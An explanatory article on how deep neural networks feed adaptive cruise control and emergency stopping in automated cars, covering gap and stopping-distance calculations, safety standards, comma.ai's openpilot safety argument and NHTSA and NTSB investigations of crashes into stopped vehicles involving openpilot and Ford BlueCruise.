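# Deep neural networks in adaptive cruise control and emergency stopping manoeuvres of automated vehicles

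## How a neural network comes to control a car's speed and stopping place

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a car at a speed the driver has set and slows it to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. An emergency stopping manoeuvre brings a car to rest when something blocks the road or the automation cannot continue the trip. Both depend on a few quantities: the distance to the next vehicle, how fast the gap is closing, how hard to brake and, for a car that has to leave traffic, where to stop. In a growing number of vehicles, a deep neural network supplies at least one of these. A deep neural network, or network for short, is a program with many layers of adjustable numbers. Training on examples sets those numbers, replacing rules that a programmer would otherwise write by hand.

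### Two modes and a gap rule

ACC alternates between two modes. On a clear road it acts like ordinary cruise control and tracks the set speed. Behind a slower vehicle it tracks a gap, and most systems compute the gap they aim for with one short rule:

desired gap = fixed distance + time gap × speed

The fixed distance is the space left between the cars at standstill. The time gap, in seconds, makes the spacing grow with speed. In MathWorks' *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control*, a worked example for the company's engineering software, the fixed distance is 10 m and the time gap is 1.4 s, so a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) aims for a spacing of 52 m. The controller tracks the set speed if the radar measures at least that distance, and otherwise tracks the spacing.

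Studies in the mid-1990s ruled out keeping a constant distance because it fails basic stability tests, although it would be simpler and fit more cars on a road, according to *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025). A line of cars is stable if a small slowdown by one car dies away along the cars behind it instead of growing. A constant time gap also leaves the same time to react at any speed, and human drivers keep a time gap of roughly 1 to 2 seconds.

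Shang and Wang (2026), in *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control*, write the two modes as formulas for acceleration. In speed mode, acceleration is a constant times the difference between the set speed and the current speed. In gap mode, it is one constant times the gap error (actual gap minus desired gap) plus another constant times the relative speed (the lead car's speed minus the following car's speed). The second term is needed because a car can be at the desired gap and still be closing fast. These formulas reproduce the measured behaviour of commercial systems well, but they are not the manufacturers' own. Manufacturers keep their control software secret, so researchers infer its logic from driving data. For many products on sale, nobody outside the company can therefore tell which parts are neural networks and which are ordinary code.

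### Three places for a network

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s behind a van that is 40 m ahead and travelling at 25 m/s. A camera on the car's windscreen records a frame. The steps between that frame and the brakes depend on where the designers have put the network.

Neural networks are most commonly used for perception, turning pixels into a description of the scene, such as a vehicle in this lane, 40 m away, closing at 5 m/s. Measuring the closing speed requires several frames or a radar. Ordinary code then computes a desired gap of 52 m, which makes the current gap 12 m too short, so it selects gap mode and applies the formula. With illustrative constants of 0.05 and 0.3, the result is 0.05 × (−12) + 0.3 × (−5) = −2.1 m/s², a moderate braking demand that a lower-level controller converts into brake pressure.

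If the network outputs 60 m instead of 40, the code compares 60 with 52, selects speed mode and holds 30 m/s, while the real gap shrinks by 5 m every second. The code works as intended but acts on a wrong distance. Engineers call this error propagation, and *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists it as a main weakness of modular designs, in which separate programs handle perception, planning and control. Modular designs also make errors easier to trace, because an engineer can find the 60 m output in the log and see that the error came from the network.

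A network can also take over control, the step from distance and speed to acceleration. A radar, or a separate perception program, measures the van. The network replaces the formula, taking in a few numbers (in the MathWorks design they would be the set speed, the time gap, the car's own speed, the distance and the relative speed) and returning the acceleration. *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual motive, which is that a rule-based controller takes a long time to tune by hand and then performs poorly in situations its developers did not foresee. With only five inputs, an analyst can hope to cover their whole range, which is impossible with the millions of pixel values in a camera image.

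In the end-to-end arrangement, the network takes in the frame and outputs a driving action. This may be an acceleration and a steering angle, or a planned path from which a conventional controller works out the braking. The system need not calculate the distance to the van as an explicit number.

Kuutti and colleagues trace this idea to ALVINN, a 1989 system whose network had 960 inputs, a hidden layer of four units and 30 outputs, each standing for a steering direction. It learned from a human driver's steering on 150 m of road and then steered for up to 22 miles without intervention. A later system from the chip maker NVIDIA used nine layers and 250,000 adjustable parameters, and covered 10 miles of highway unaided, although that measure left out lane changes and turns. Both systems only steered, and speed control came later. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026)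 describe version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, as a single network from camera input to vehicle actuation that replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code.

They describe a typical two-phase training process for such networks. In the first phase, the network learns to imitate competent human drivers, so it drives naturally in common situations but poorly in rare ones. The second phase uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), largely in simulation, to train the network on those rare situations.

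*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded, because many systems described this way still contain recognisable perception and prediction stages, which engineers train jointly to produce a good driving plan. Others have no explicit perception step. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the label how much of a system's workings can be inspected.

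### How far ahead the car has to detect

The distance a car needs to stop has two parts. First comes the delay between the moment an obstacle becomes detectable and the moment the brakes bite. During it the car covers delay × speed. Then the brakes take the same amount off the speed every second, so the stop lasts speed ÷ braking seconds. The average speed over that time is half the initial speed, which gives speed² ÷ (2 × braking). Together:

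stopping distance = delay × speed + speed² / (2 × braking)

A car travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary car in its lane covers 15 m during a 0.5 s delay before braking. Braking at a firm but ordinary 3.5 m/s² takes another 129 m, for a total of about 144 m. An emergency stop at 8 m/s² takes 56 m, which brings the total to about 71 m. At the MathWorks limit for ACC braking, 3 m/s², the total is 165 m. Speed has the largest effect because braking distance grows with its square. At 15 m/s, the 144 m falls to 40 m.

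These distances are much longer than the 52 m that the gap rule gives at the same speed. The rule works in flowing traffic because the car ahead also needs room to stop. Shang and Wang's more general formula accounts for this by subtracting the square of the lead car's speed from the square of the following car's speed. If both cars travel at 30 m/s and can brake equally hard, the braking terms cancel, leaving only the 15 m travelled during the delay, plus a small margin. If the car ahead is stationary, nothing is subtracted, and the gap must cover the full stopping distance. If the van in front swerves aside and uncovers a stopped car 52 m ahead, the following car would have to brake at about 12 m/s², 50% harder than in the emergency stop above.

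The detection requirement therefore comes from the stopped car, not the slower one. For an ordinary stop from 30 m/s, the system has to establish at 144 m that an object is a stationary vehicle in its lane. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a car 1.8 m across is about 21 pixels wide at that distance and about 42 at 71 m. The automated vehicle travels 3 m for every tenth of a second it waits for a better view.

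For comparison, the ACC model in the traffic simulator SUMO switches from speed control to gap control at a spacing of 100 m. A real car that first reacted to a stationary vehicle at 100 m, with the same half-second delay, would need to brake at 5.3 m/s² to stop in time. If its ACC could brake at only 3.5 m/s², it would hit the stopped vehicle at about 17 m/s, or 63 km/h.

A network that triggers the brakes can make two kinds of error. An error of omission is a failure to do something needed, such as not braking for a stopped car. An error of commission is a harmful action, such as braking hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a camera that detects animals, where a missed animal risks a collision and a false detection risks a rear-end crash. Making a given network brake on weaker evidence reduces omissions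 but increases commissions, and reducing both requires better evidence or a better network.

### What a supervising driver changes

Which of the two errors matters more depends on whether a human is supervising. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, sorts driving automation into levels by how human and machine divide the work. At Level 1 the system controls speed or steering, so ACC alone is Level 1. At Level 2 it controls both. At both levels the driver must supervise at all times, and the system is usually called driver assistance. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task under stated conditions but can prompt a human to take over. These conditions, such as types of road, speeds and weather, form the operational design domain. At Level 4 the system must also be able to bring the car to a safe stop without human help, and at Level 5 it must do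 the same on any road a human could manage. Highly automated vehicles are those at Levels 3 and 4. Automatic emergency braking has no level, because it intervenes only for a moment.

A level of automation describes how the driver and the system divide duties, and is a poor guide to how well the system drives. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe Tesla's supervised system as capable of driving an entire journey, yet the driver remains responsible throughout and must be ready to intervene.

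That duty directly affects the safety engineering. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on electronic malfunctions, rates a hazard by its frequency, severity and controllability, meaning the chance that the people at risk can still avoid the harm. An attentive driver improves the controllability rating, because if ACC misses a stopped car, the driver can brake, much as in a car without ACC. Designers must then focus more on making the system easy to override, keeping its interventions mild enough to correct and making sure that the driver is watching.

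Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, work through a case in which another car cuts into the gap and brakes. ACC may then need to brake harder than its designers allow. A human driver would probably have seen the manoeuvre coming and braked earlier and more gently. The design is defensible as long as the driver is paying attention, but Monkhouse and colleagues note that people who are out of the control loop monitor badly, respond late and sometimes overreact. A car at 30 m/s travels another 30 m for each second the driver is late.

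Without a human supervisor, a safety assessment can no longer take credit for controllability, the driver's ability to avoid harm when the system fails, and the system is responsible for everything the network misses. Level 3 is already demanding because SAE International expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks the human to take over. At 30 m/s, a car travels 150 m in five seconds, and there may be a stopped car anywhere in that distance.

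### Stopping in the lane or reaching the shoulder

When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collect almost 30 possible reasons for such a manoeuvre in three groups. In the first, something such as a sensor or the power supply fails or changes while the car is within its operational design domain. In the second, the car reaches the limits of that domain. In the third, something happens that the designers did not consider.

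The simplest manoeuvre is to brake in the current lane, which requires little more than working brakes and enough steering to stay in the lane. Reaching a safe zone, a place suited to stopping such as a hard shoulder, requires much more. The system has to find a shoulder, establish that it is free, check the lanes in between, cross them and stop at a chosen point. Most of this is perception and planning, which neural networks carry out, and a fault in perception or planning may be the reason the car has to stop.

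Kröger and Brettin judge that stopping on the shoulder of a motorway normally carries the least risk, while a car standing in a live lane is exposed to traffic arriving at full speed. On slower roads the difference is smaller. They offer these rankings as illustrations and have not measured the risks. They also point out that even the least risky stop available may carry an unacceptable risk. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) does not count a manoeuvre as a minimal risk manoeuvre if it ignores the car's surroundings, even if it happens to end well. A stopped car can also endanger people other than its occupants, for instance by blocking an ambulance.

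The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), uses three cases to examine whether a stop in a live lane counts as a minimal risk condition. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver, human or automated, could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is the best possible outcome. The same is true if a blizzard makes the road impassable. In the third case, a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors. Stopping in the lane may again be the best this system can manage, but the car can still roll and the shoulder is free, so a working system would have stopped on the shoulder. Smith therefore distinguishes the condition a system can attain from the condition one should expect given the vehicle and the road, leaving aside the weaknesses of the automation.

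If any stop a system could manage counted as its minimal risk condition, a system that could only brake in its lane would qualify for Level 4, and Level 3 would no longer be a separate level. On Smith's reading, a Level 4 developer promises that the car will reliably leave the traffic lane unless the vehicle or the road prevents it. At Level 3, a human has to be ready to take over because the developer does not promise this.

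### Why the usual software checks do not fit

Verification means showing, by proof or test, that a system meets a stated requirement. Hand-written car software has a well-established routine for this. Colleagues read the code, testers run it until they have exercised every branch, which they measure as coverage, and engineers trace each requirement to the lines that implement it.

SMILE, a Swedish research project that included Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo, examined what happens to this routine when the software is a neural network. Borg and colleagues report on the project's six workshops with industry, a review of 64 papers and a survey of 49 practitioners carried out in 2017. They concluded that ISO 26262 largely contradicts the nature of neural networks.

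Code review fails because a network's program text is short and generic, and its behaviour depends on trained numbers, of which there may be hundreds of millions, none meaningful on its own. Coverage is useful for hand-written code because different situations take different branches, so an unexercised branch is a warning. It fails for a typical network, which performs much the same arithmetic on every image. A single picture of an empty road can exercise nearly all of the code without testing how the network responds to stopped cars. Tracing fails because no line implements "detect a stationary vehicle at 144 m". The requirement itself is also hard to write down, since nobody can list in advance everything a stationary vehicle may look like.

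The workshops left several basic questions open, including whether engineers should treat a misclassification like a random hardware failure, with a target rate, and what would count as sufficient coverage of a network. The survey suggests that companies were struggling with this gap. Of the 49 respondents, 29 said their organisations found verifying such features particularly difficult, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. The sample was small and recruited partly through the project's own contacts, and none of the respondents claimed to be an expert in machine learning. Standards bodies have done more work on the subject since then, but the mismatch, which comes from how networks operate, remains.

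ISO 26262 is also limited to malfunctions, as *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues, 2018) stresses. It leaves open whether a system that works as designed behaves safely. A network that outputs 60 m for a van that is 40 m away has not malfunctioned in this sense, because the chip works and the program has no bug.

Testing on recorded data helps, within limits. A network can fail on an out-of-distribution input, one unlike its training data, and the network's own driving produces such inputs. Kuutti and colleagues explain that during training on recordings, the network's outputs do not affect what it receives next, whereas on the road, braking slightly late leads to a closer, faster approach than the human drivers in the recordings ever allowed.

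The SMILE participants favoured a remedy outside the network, which they called a safety cage. A monitor checks whether the current input resembles the training data. If it does not, control passes to a fallback controller, a simpler program without machine learning that engineers can check in the traditional way. The hard part is building a monitor that recognises unfamiliar input reliably and in time.

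### The safety case

No single check is enough to show that a system is safe, so developers have to combine different kinds of evidence, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a main claim, for example that an ACC system does not add an unacceptable risk of rear-end collisions on dry motorways in daylight, and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. In this example, one smaller claim is that the network detects stationary cars at 144 m at a stated rate, which test recordings support. Another is that the code brakes whenever the network's output includes such a car, which conventional review and coverage testing can establish. A third is that the driver can override the system at any moment, which trials with real drivers confirm.

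In 2019 Borg and colleagues observed that the safety arguments for the automated features then on the market all relied on a human who was ready to take over. Such an argument needs only a fairly weak claim about the network. If a car has no supervising driver, its safety argument depends much more on the claim about the network, or about whatever contains the network's errors. A detection rate measured on test recordings holds only for roads that resemble the recordings.

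## openpilot: a safety argument that does not rely on the network

When a human supervises the car, a developer can try to argue that the system is safe without making any claims about the network. The American company comma.ai does this for openpilot, its driver assistance system.

comma.ai sells a device, containing cameras and a computer, that owners mount on the windscreen and connect to the car's electronics. On more than 325 car models, openpilot then takes over ACC and keeps the car centred in its lane, which makes it a Level 2 system. The company publishes the source code, so outsiders can see where the network ends and ordinary code begins. That openness goes back to 2016. As Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) recounts, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked for information about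 a product the company was planning. The founder, George Hotz, cancelled the product and released the software as open source. Anyone can therefore modify openpilot, and many owners run modified versions, known as forks.

### From camera image to speed command

openpilot's driving network takes in images from the road-facing cameras and outputs several predictions at once. It estimates where the vehicle ahead is and how fast it is moving. It also outputs a plan for the car itself, as a position, speed and acceleration at each of 33 future moments, which it has learned from recordings of human driving. A further output is the probability that a human driver would now press the accelerator or the brake.

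A hand-written program, the planner, turns these predictions into speed commands. comma.ai revises it from release to release, but an older version, *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner*, shows the main steps. Twenty times a second, the planner collects the car's speed, the speed the driver has set, data on the lead vehicle (to which a radar can contribute) and the network's plan. It passes these to an optimiser, which uses model predictive control to calculate a smooth series of speeds for the next few seconds that respects the gap to the lead vehicle and the acceleration limits. The planner uses only the start of that series before repeating the calculation with fresh data.

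In the default mode, which comma.ai calls Chill, openpilot's speed control amounts to conventional ACC. The network mainly supplies perception, and hand-written code decides when to brake. The code caps acceleration at 1.6 m/s² from standstill, 0.8 m/s² at 25 m/s and 0.6 m/s² at 40 m/s. In bends it lowers the cap further, using a formula for sideways acceleration that the programmers call incorrect in a code comment. By comma.ai's reasoning, a known error there is acceptable because openpilot's safety limits are in a different program.

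The other mode, called Experimental, is closer to end-to-end driving. The planner also follows the network's plan for the car's speed, so the car can slow down for a red light or a sharp bend with no vehicle ahead. Wider, fixed limits replace the caps that depend on speed. In March 2025 comma.ai added a limited form of this to the default mode, called Gas Gating. If the network predicts that a human would not press the accelerator, for example on the approach to a traffic light, openpilot does not accelerate. The company described its speed control at the time as less mature than its steering, which already followed the network's plan end to end.

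On some cars openpilot only steers, and the manufacturer's ACC still controls the speed. An investigator therefore has to find out which of the two controlled the braking in a given crash.

### What the safety code lets through

openpilot controls a car by sending messages on its CAN bus, the wiring over which the car's computers exchange data. Every message has to pass through the panda, a small separate processor that runs hand-written safety code and no neural network. comma.ai explains the procedure in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post from the time of an earlier device.

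The panda keeps a variable called "controls_allowed". While it is false, the panda blocks all control messages, whatever the network and the planner output. Turning on cruise control makes it true, and messages can then reach the car. Cancelling cruise control makes it false again, and any press of the brake pedal does so immediately. In the standard version, pressing the accelerator also makes it false, but a setting lets the driver accelerate without switching openpilot off, as General Motors' and Tesla's own systems do.

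When control messages can pass, two more sets of limits restrict them. openpilot uses only the types of message that the carmaker designed for driver assistance, so the car's built-in limits still apply. comma.ai's engineers tested how cars react to injected messages, then added their own limits to the panda.

The company cites two international standards for these limits. ISO 15622, the standard for ACC, allows automatic braking of at most 3.5 m/s² and acceleration of at most 2 m/s² at motorway speeds, both averaged over two seconds. openpilot uses the same two figures. ISO 11270, the standard for lane-keeping systems, limits sideways acceleration to 3 m/s². According to *Safety*, a page of comma.ai's current documentation, a car steering as hard as the sideways limits permit takes 0.9 seconds to move 1 m to the side.

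These figures let us calculate the worst effect of a wrong command. Suppose the network falsely detects a vehicle and openpilot brakes at 3.5 m/s². After one second the car is 3.5 m/s slower and the gap to the car behind has shrunk by less than 2 m. After two seconds it is 7 m/s slower and the gap has shrunk by 7 m. That can still cause a crash if a lorry is following closely, but the danger grows gradually, and the driver can end the braking by taking over.

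The usual software checks, which work poorly on neural networks, suit this code well. It is short, its branches correspond to different situations, and an engineer can point to the lines that make the brake pedal cancel openpilot. comma.ai writes the safety-relevant parts to MISRA C:2012, a strict set of rules for programming in C, and tests each release in simulation, on the hardware and in cars. Since 2025 it has also used mutation testing, in which developers plant small faults in the safety code to check that the tests catch them.

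### The argument in premises

*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* sets out three principles, which serve as the premises of the argument:

1. The driver is always paying attention.
2. The driver can retake manual control immediately at any moment.
3. The car never alters its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely.

If all three hold, an attentive driver has the time and the means to correct anything the network does. comma.ai concludes that openpilot's functional safety, meaning its protection against malfunctions, does not depend on the neural network. It invites users to change the driving models, tuning, controls and sensors, as long as they do not change the panda code or the driver monitoring.

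This approach rests on the company's view that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". Drivers must never rely on the car to start or continue an action, only to refrain from certain things, such as jerking the wheel or carrying on after they have pressed the brake. Engineers call such a system fail-passive, meaning that when something goes wrong it stops acting and the human continues driving.

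One advantage of the argument is that its second and third premises concern a small program that engineers can check by established methods, so comma.ai can replace the network several times a year without revisiting those premises, however the new network behaves. The panda applies the same limits to every command, so unlike the SMILE project's safety cage, it needs no monitor for unfamiliar images, and a person serves as the fallback controller.

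The argument therefore depends heavily on the first premise, that the driver is alert. comma.ai supports this premise with a camera that watches the driver, but a neural network interprets the images, running on the same device as the driving network. In 2026 the company retrained it to recognise phone use better, using labels generated by a large vision-language model. Among 71 devices on test versions of the software, drivers then used their phones noticeably less while openpilot was on. This result is encouraging, but it also means that a better network made openpilot safer, so the claim that safety does not rely on the network covers only the second and third premises. In *Safety*, comma.ai calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient", and lists only the other two premises as the main requirements on the system itself.

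The third premise is partly a claim about drivers. A typical American motorway lane is 3.7 m wide, so a car 1.85 m across has about 0.9 m to spare on each side. If the network steers wrongly at full permitted strength, the car reaches the lane marking in a little under 0.9 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel feels the movement as it starts. However, comma.ai advertises hands-free driving, and the older post accepts camera monitoring without a hands-on-wheel detector. A driver whose hands are in their lap would have to notice the drift, reach for the wheel and correct it in the same 0.9 seconds. The company derives that figure from the standards, not from measurements of its users' response times.

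### Braking that never comes

Even if all three premises hold, they protect mainly against errors of commission. The panda can reject a command that is too strong but cannot supply a missing one. It has no camera, so it cannot detect a stationary car in the lane. If the network misses that car, openpilot keeps sending mild commands to hold the speed, all of them within the limits.

Holding a speed also takes continuous use of the accelerator, so it is not quite "doing nothing". Suppose openpilot is following a van at 25 m/s with a set speed of 30 m/s. The van swerves aside and uncovers a stopped car 100 m ahead, which the network does not detect. The planner can then accelerate towards the set speed at up to 0.8 m/s². At that rate, if the driver did not intervene, the car would hit the obstacle about 3.8 seconds later at 28 m/s, with a quarter more kinetic energy than if it had held its speed.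 The network's failure to detect the stopped car would thus lead the planner to take a harmful action, which the panda would not block.

The premises also leave open how the driver is to discover such an error. The driver can feel a false braking command, but a missing one feels like normal driving until the car should have slowed down. At 30 m/s, a system limited to 3.5 m/s² has to start braking 129 m before a stationary car. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s² has to notice the problem at least 101 m before it. The car covers the distance between those two points in 0.9 seconds, so a driver who waits to see whether openpilot will brake has less than a second to conclude that it will not. To be safe, the driver has to brake for stationary vehicles as if openpilot were not there. This becomes harder the more often openpilot handles them correctly, because people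 come to over-rely on automation that usually works.

The braking limit is meant to keep false braking mild, but it also restricts justified braking, so when the network detects a stationary car late, the driver has to supply the additional braking. The planner issues a forward collision warning when it calculates that a crash is imminent. That calculation uses the same data on the vehicle ahead, so a car missing from the data triggers neither braking nor a warning. In its official releases, comma.ai leaves the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking switched on as a safeguard independent of openpilot.

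Comma.ai warns its users about this weakness. Infobae reports that the company's website lists stationary vehicles in the same lane among the things that can impair its ACC, and says the system is limited by design when hard braking is necessary. Drivers must be ready to take over at all times.

### Five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened preliminary evaluation PE26007 into this kind of failure. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the evaluation covers openpilot and an estimated 30,000 devices from comma.ai's last three hardware generations. The office lists five crashes in which cars with these devices ran into stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four of the five injured another 11. The information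 came from police, a consumer complaint and crash reports that companies must file under a standing NHTSA order. In the office's early assessment, openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

That wording covers two faults. If openpilot did not detect the vehicle, the problem is probably in the network. If it detected the vehicle but did not respond adequately, the cause could be the planner, the braking limit or a detection that came too late. NHTSA has not said publicly which fault it suspects in any of the five cases.

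It is also unclear whether openpilot was driving in each crash. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* describes the system as powered on or engaged in all five crashes, while Lambert reports that the office has confirmed this for "multiple crashes". A device can be powered on without being engaged. When "controls_allowed" is false, the panda blocks the device's commands and the human drives.

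The best-documented crash happened in February 2026 on Interstate 10 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, shortly before 8:30 on a Sunday evening. According to WBRZ's *LSP investigating crash that left 2 people from Ohio dead*, a Toyota RAV4 in the left lane struck an empty, marked police car that was stopped there with its emergency lights on while officers investigated an earlier crash. Two people in the Toyota died. Infobae reports that both were sitting in the back, so they were not supervising the system. The driver and front passenger survived with moderate injuries.

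In its crash report to NHTSA, comma.ai stated that the device in the Toyota appeared to be running third-party software, which Infobae identifies as FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot. NHTSA has said that modified versions may also have played a part in some of the other crashes. comma.ai's rules forbid forks from disabling or weakening the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and braking. A fork that changes the safety code must still pass the full set of safety tests and may not use the openpilot name. The penalty for breaking these rules is a ban from comma.ai's servers, which does not remove the software from cars that already have it.

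How much the fork matters depends on what its developers changed and what the owner had switched on. If this copy of FrogPilot had weakened the driver monitoring or the panda code, it did not meet the conditions of comma.ai's safety argument, and the crash is weak evidence about official openpilot. If it had changed only the network or the planner, the argument should apply in full, because comma.ai told users that they could alter those parts without compromising functional safety. In that case, comma.ai could not exclude the crash from its safety argument on the grounds that the network was different. No public evidence yet shows which parts of the software differed in the Louisiana car.

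The driver's condition is in dispute as well. Police arrested him in August 2026, and WBRZ's *Washington man accused of driving high on MDMA* (2026) reports the accusation that he was under the influence of the drug at the time. If the accusation is true, the first premise failed, and the same driver might have hit the police car without automation. It would also show a limit of the driver monitoring, which looks for signs of distraction and drowsiness, because an intoxicated driver who faces the road may show neither.

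comma.ai could fairly reply that its argument is conditional. It promises safe operation with an attentive driver, and a crash with an inattentive one does not contradict it. Its functional safety may even have worked perfectly in all five crashes, with a brake pedal that would have cancelled openpilot at once and no command above the limits. But then the argument does not address the main danger. People can die in a car whose safety code does everything it should, because what decides the outcome is whether the network detects the stopped vehicle and, if it does not, whether the driver does. comma.ai's own wording leaves room for this, since it calls safety overall "a holistic thing" and claims independence from the network only for functional safety.

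In its investigation, NHTSA plans to examine both openpilot's performance and the safeguards meant to ensure safe operation, according to Carscoops. Lambert notes that the agency also gives a lot of space to comma.ai's marketing. It quotes the promise of "hands free driving for the car you already have" and the line that openpilot can drive for hours without intervention, although the company's small print requires an alert driver throughout. The first premise of the safety argument is that the driver is paying attention, so advertising that encourages people to relax is a safety matter.

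To get a crash rate from five crashes among 30,000 devices, one would need the distance driven with openpilot engaged and a comparison with similar drivers on similar roads using factory-fitted ACC or none. Lambert found four of the five reports in NHTSA's public data, but only one of those crashes, in Louisiana, was fatal, so the details of the second fatal crash are also missing.

Infobae reports that neither comma.ai nor Hotz, who stopped running the company day to day in 2022 but remains one of its main owners, answered journalists' requests for comment in September. A preliminary evaluation is the first stage of an NHTSA investigation and contains no finding that a defect exists. If the evidence warrants it, NHTSA then conducts an engineering analysis to determine how widespread and severe the problem is. In early December 2026, the ten most recent investigations on NHTSA's list included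 no engineering analysis involving comma.ai.

openpilot's own records could settle part of the question. In every cycle, the planner in the older release published whether it had a lead vehicle, which input was determining its plan and whether it had triggered a collision warning. If logs of this kind survive from the five crashes, investigators can tell a stopped car that openpilot never registered from one that it registered and braked for too late.

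## Missed stopped cars and false braking: the Ford BlueCruise and Tesla investigations

US investigators have published data on two fatal crashes of Ford cars into stopped vehicles, including much of the kind of data still missing for the openpilot crashes. They also asked Ford why its cruise control does not brake for stationary vehicles at motorway speed. Ford answered that the system would then brake too often for things that are not vehicles.

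### Why most alarms can be false

An obstacle detector, whether or not it is a neural network, gives each object ahead a score for how likely it is to be a vehicle in the car's path. The car brakes if the score exceeds a threshold that designers choose. The scores of real vehicles overlap with those of bridges, signs and shadows, especially at long range, so raising the threshold reduces false braking but makes the car miss more stopped cars.

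The choice is harder because stopped cars are rare. Suppose that a fleet passes a million harmless stationary objects for every 100 stopped vehicles in its lane. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Threshold | Stopped vehicles detected | Stopped vehicles missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |
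| High | 50 | 50 | 10 | 83% |

At the low threshold, the detector correctly classifies 99% of the stopped vehicles and 99% of the harmless objects, but about 99 of every 100 alarms are false because there are 10,000 times as many harmless objects as stopped vehicles. If the threshold is raised until most alarms are real, the detector misses half the stopped vehicles.

A closer view would improve every row, but a faster car has to start braking from further away, where the evidence is weaker.

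### Ford's speed cut-off

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways at up to 80 mph (129 km/h), while a camera checks where they are looking. Its ACC uses data from a forward camera and radar. According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), Ford designed the ACC not to respond to stationary objects when the car approaches them at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and issues recommendations, puts the cut-off at 65 mph in its final report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

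"Stationary" here means the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving, so the rule should not affect a car they tracked as it braked to a stop. The distinction suits radar, which measures the speed of moving objects well but can falsely detect a stationary object because of a bridge or an overpass. Ford told the NTSB that it wanted to avoid sudden, unwarranted braking and its effect on surrounding traffic, and that it believed its approach was consistent with the industry's.

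Automatic emergency braking is a separate function and has no such cut-off for vehicles, but it does require high confidence that an object is there. The software combines camera and radar data (fusion) and rates its confidence in a detected object from 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5. Ford's representatives said they would not expect current systems of this type to reach sufficient confidence for a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed.

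ACC would therefore not brake for a stopped car on a dark motorway at 70 mph, and emergency braking probably would not either. The owner's manual warns that ACC is not a collision avoidance system, but does not mention the cut-off. A driver who has watched the car brake for stationary vehicles at 50 mph has no obvious reason to expect that it won't at 70 mph.

The NTSB's report does not specify which parts of BlueCruise are neural networks. Camera systems commonly use them to recognise vehicles, so one may have produced the detections. Programmers typically write rules such as a speed cut-off or a required confidence level by hand. If Ford did so here, a better network would not make ACC brake at 70 mph for a stopped car unless someone also changed those rules.

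### San Antonio and Philadelphia

Both crashes happened at night and involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away in either crash. On 24 February 2024, one Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, when it hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. Another motorist had changed lanes to avoid it shortly before the crash.

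The module that should have stored the sensor data recorded nothing about this crash, and the NTSB could not establish why. It is therefore unknown whether the Ford's sensors detected the Honda. Above the cut-off, ACC would not have responded to a detection, but the detection could have triggered emergency braking.

The second crash happened on 3 March 2024 in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone, and both men died.

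This time the module recorded the last two seconds. At the start of the record, the Ford was about 64 m from the Elantra, but the log lists only a moving vehicle 71 m ahead and to the right, probably a car that had just swerved around the obstruction. For about the next second, it lists no vehicle. Then, 0.4 seconds before impact, a stationary vehicle appears in the log 15 m ahead, with a confidence of 0. The camera system never reported a threat, so the NTSB thinks this late detection came from the radar alone. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds.

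A saved camera image from one second before impact shows the Elantra and the shape of a person next to it. Braking at 8 m/s² from that point would still have left an impact speed of about 50 mph. Starting the same braking one second earlier would have removed most of the car's speed.

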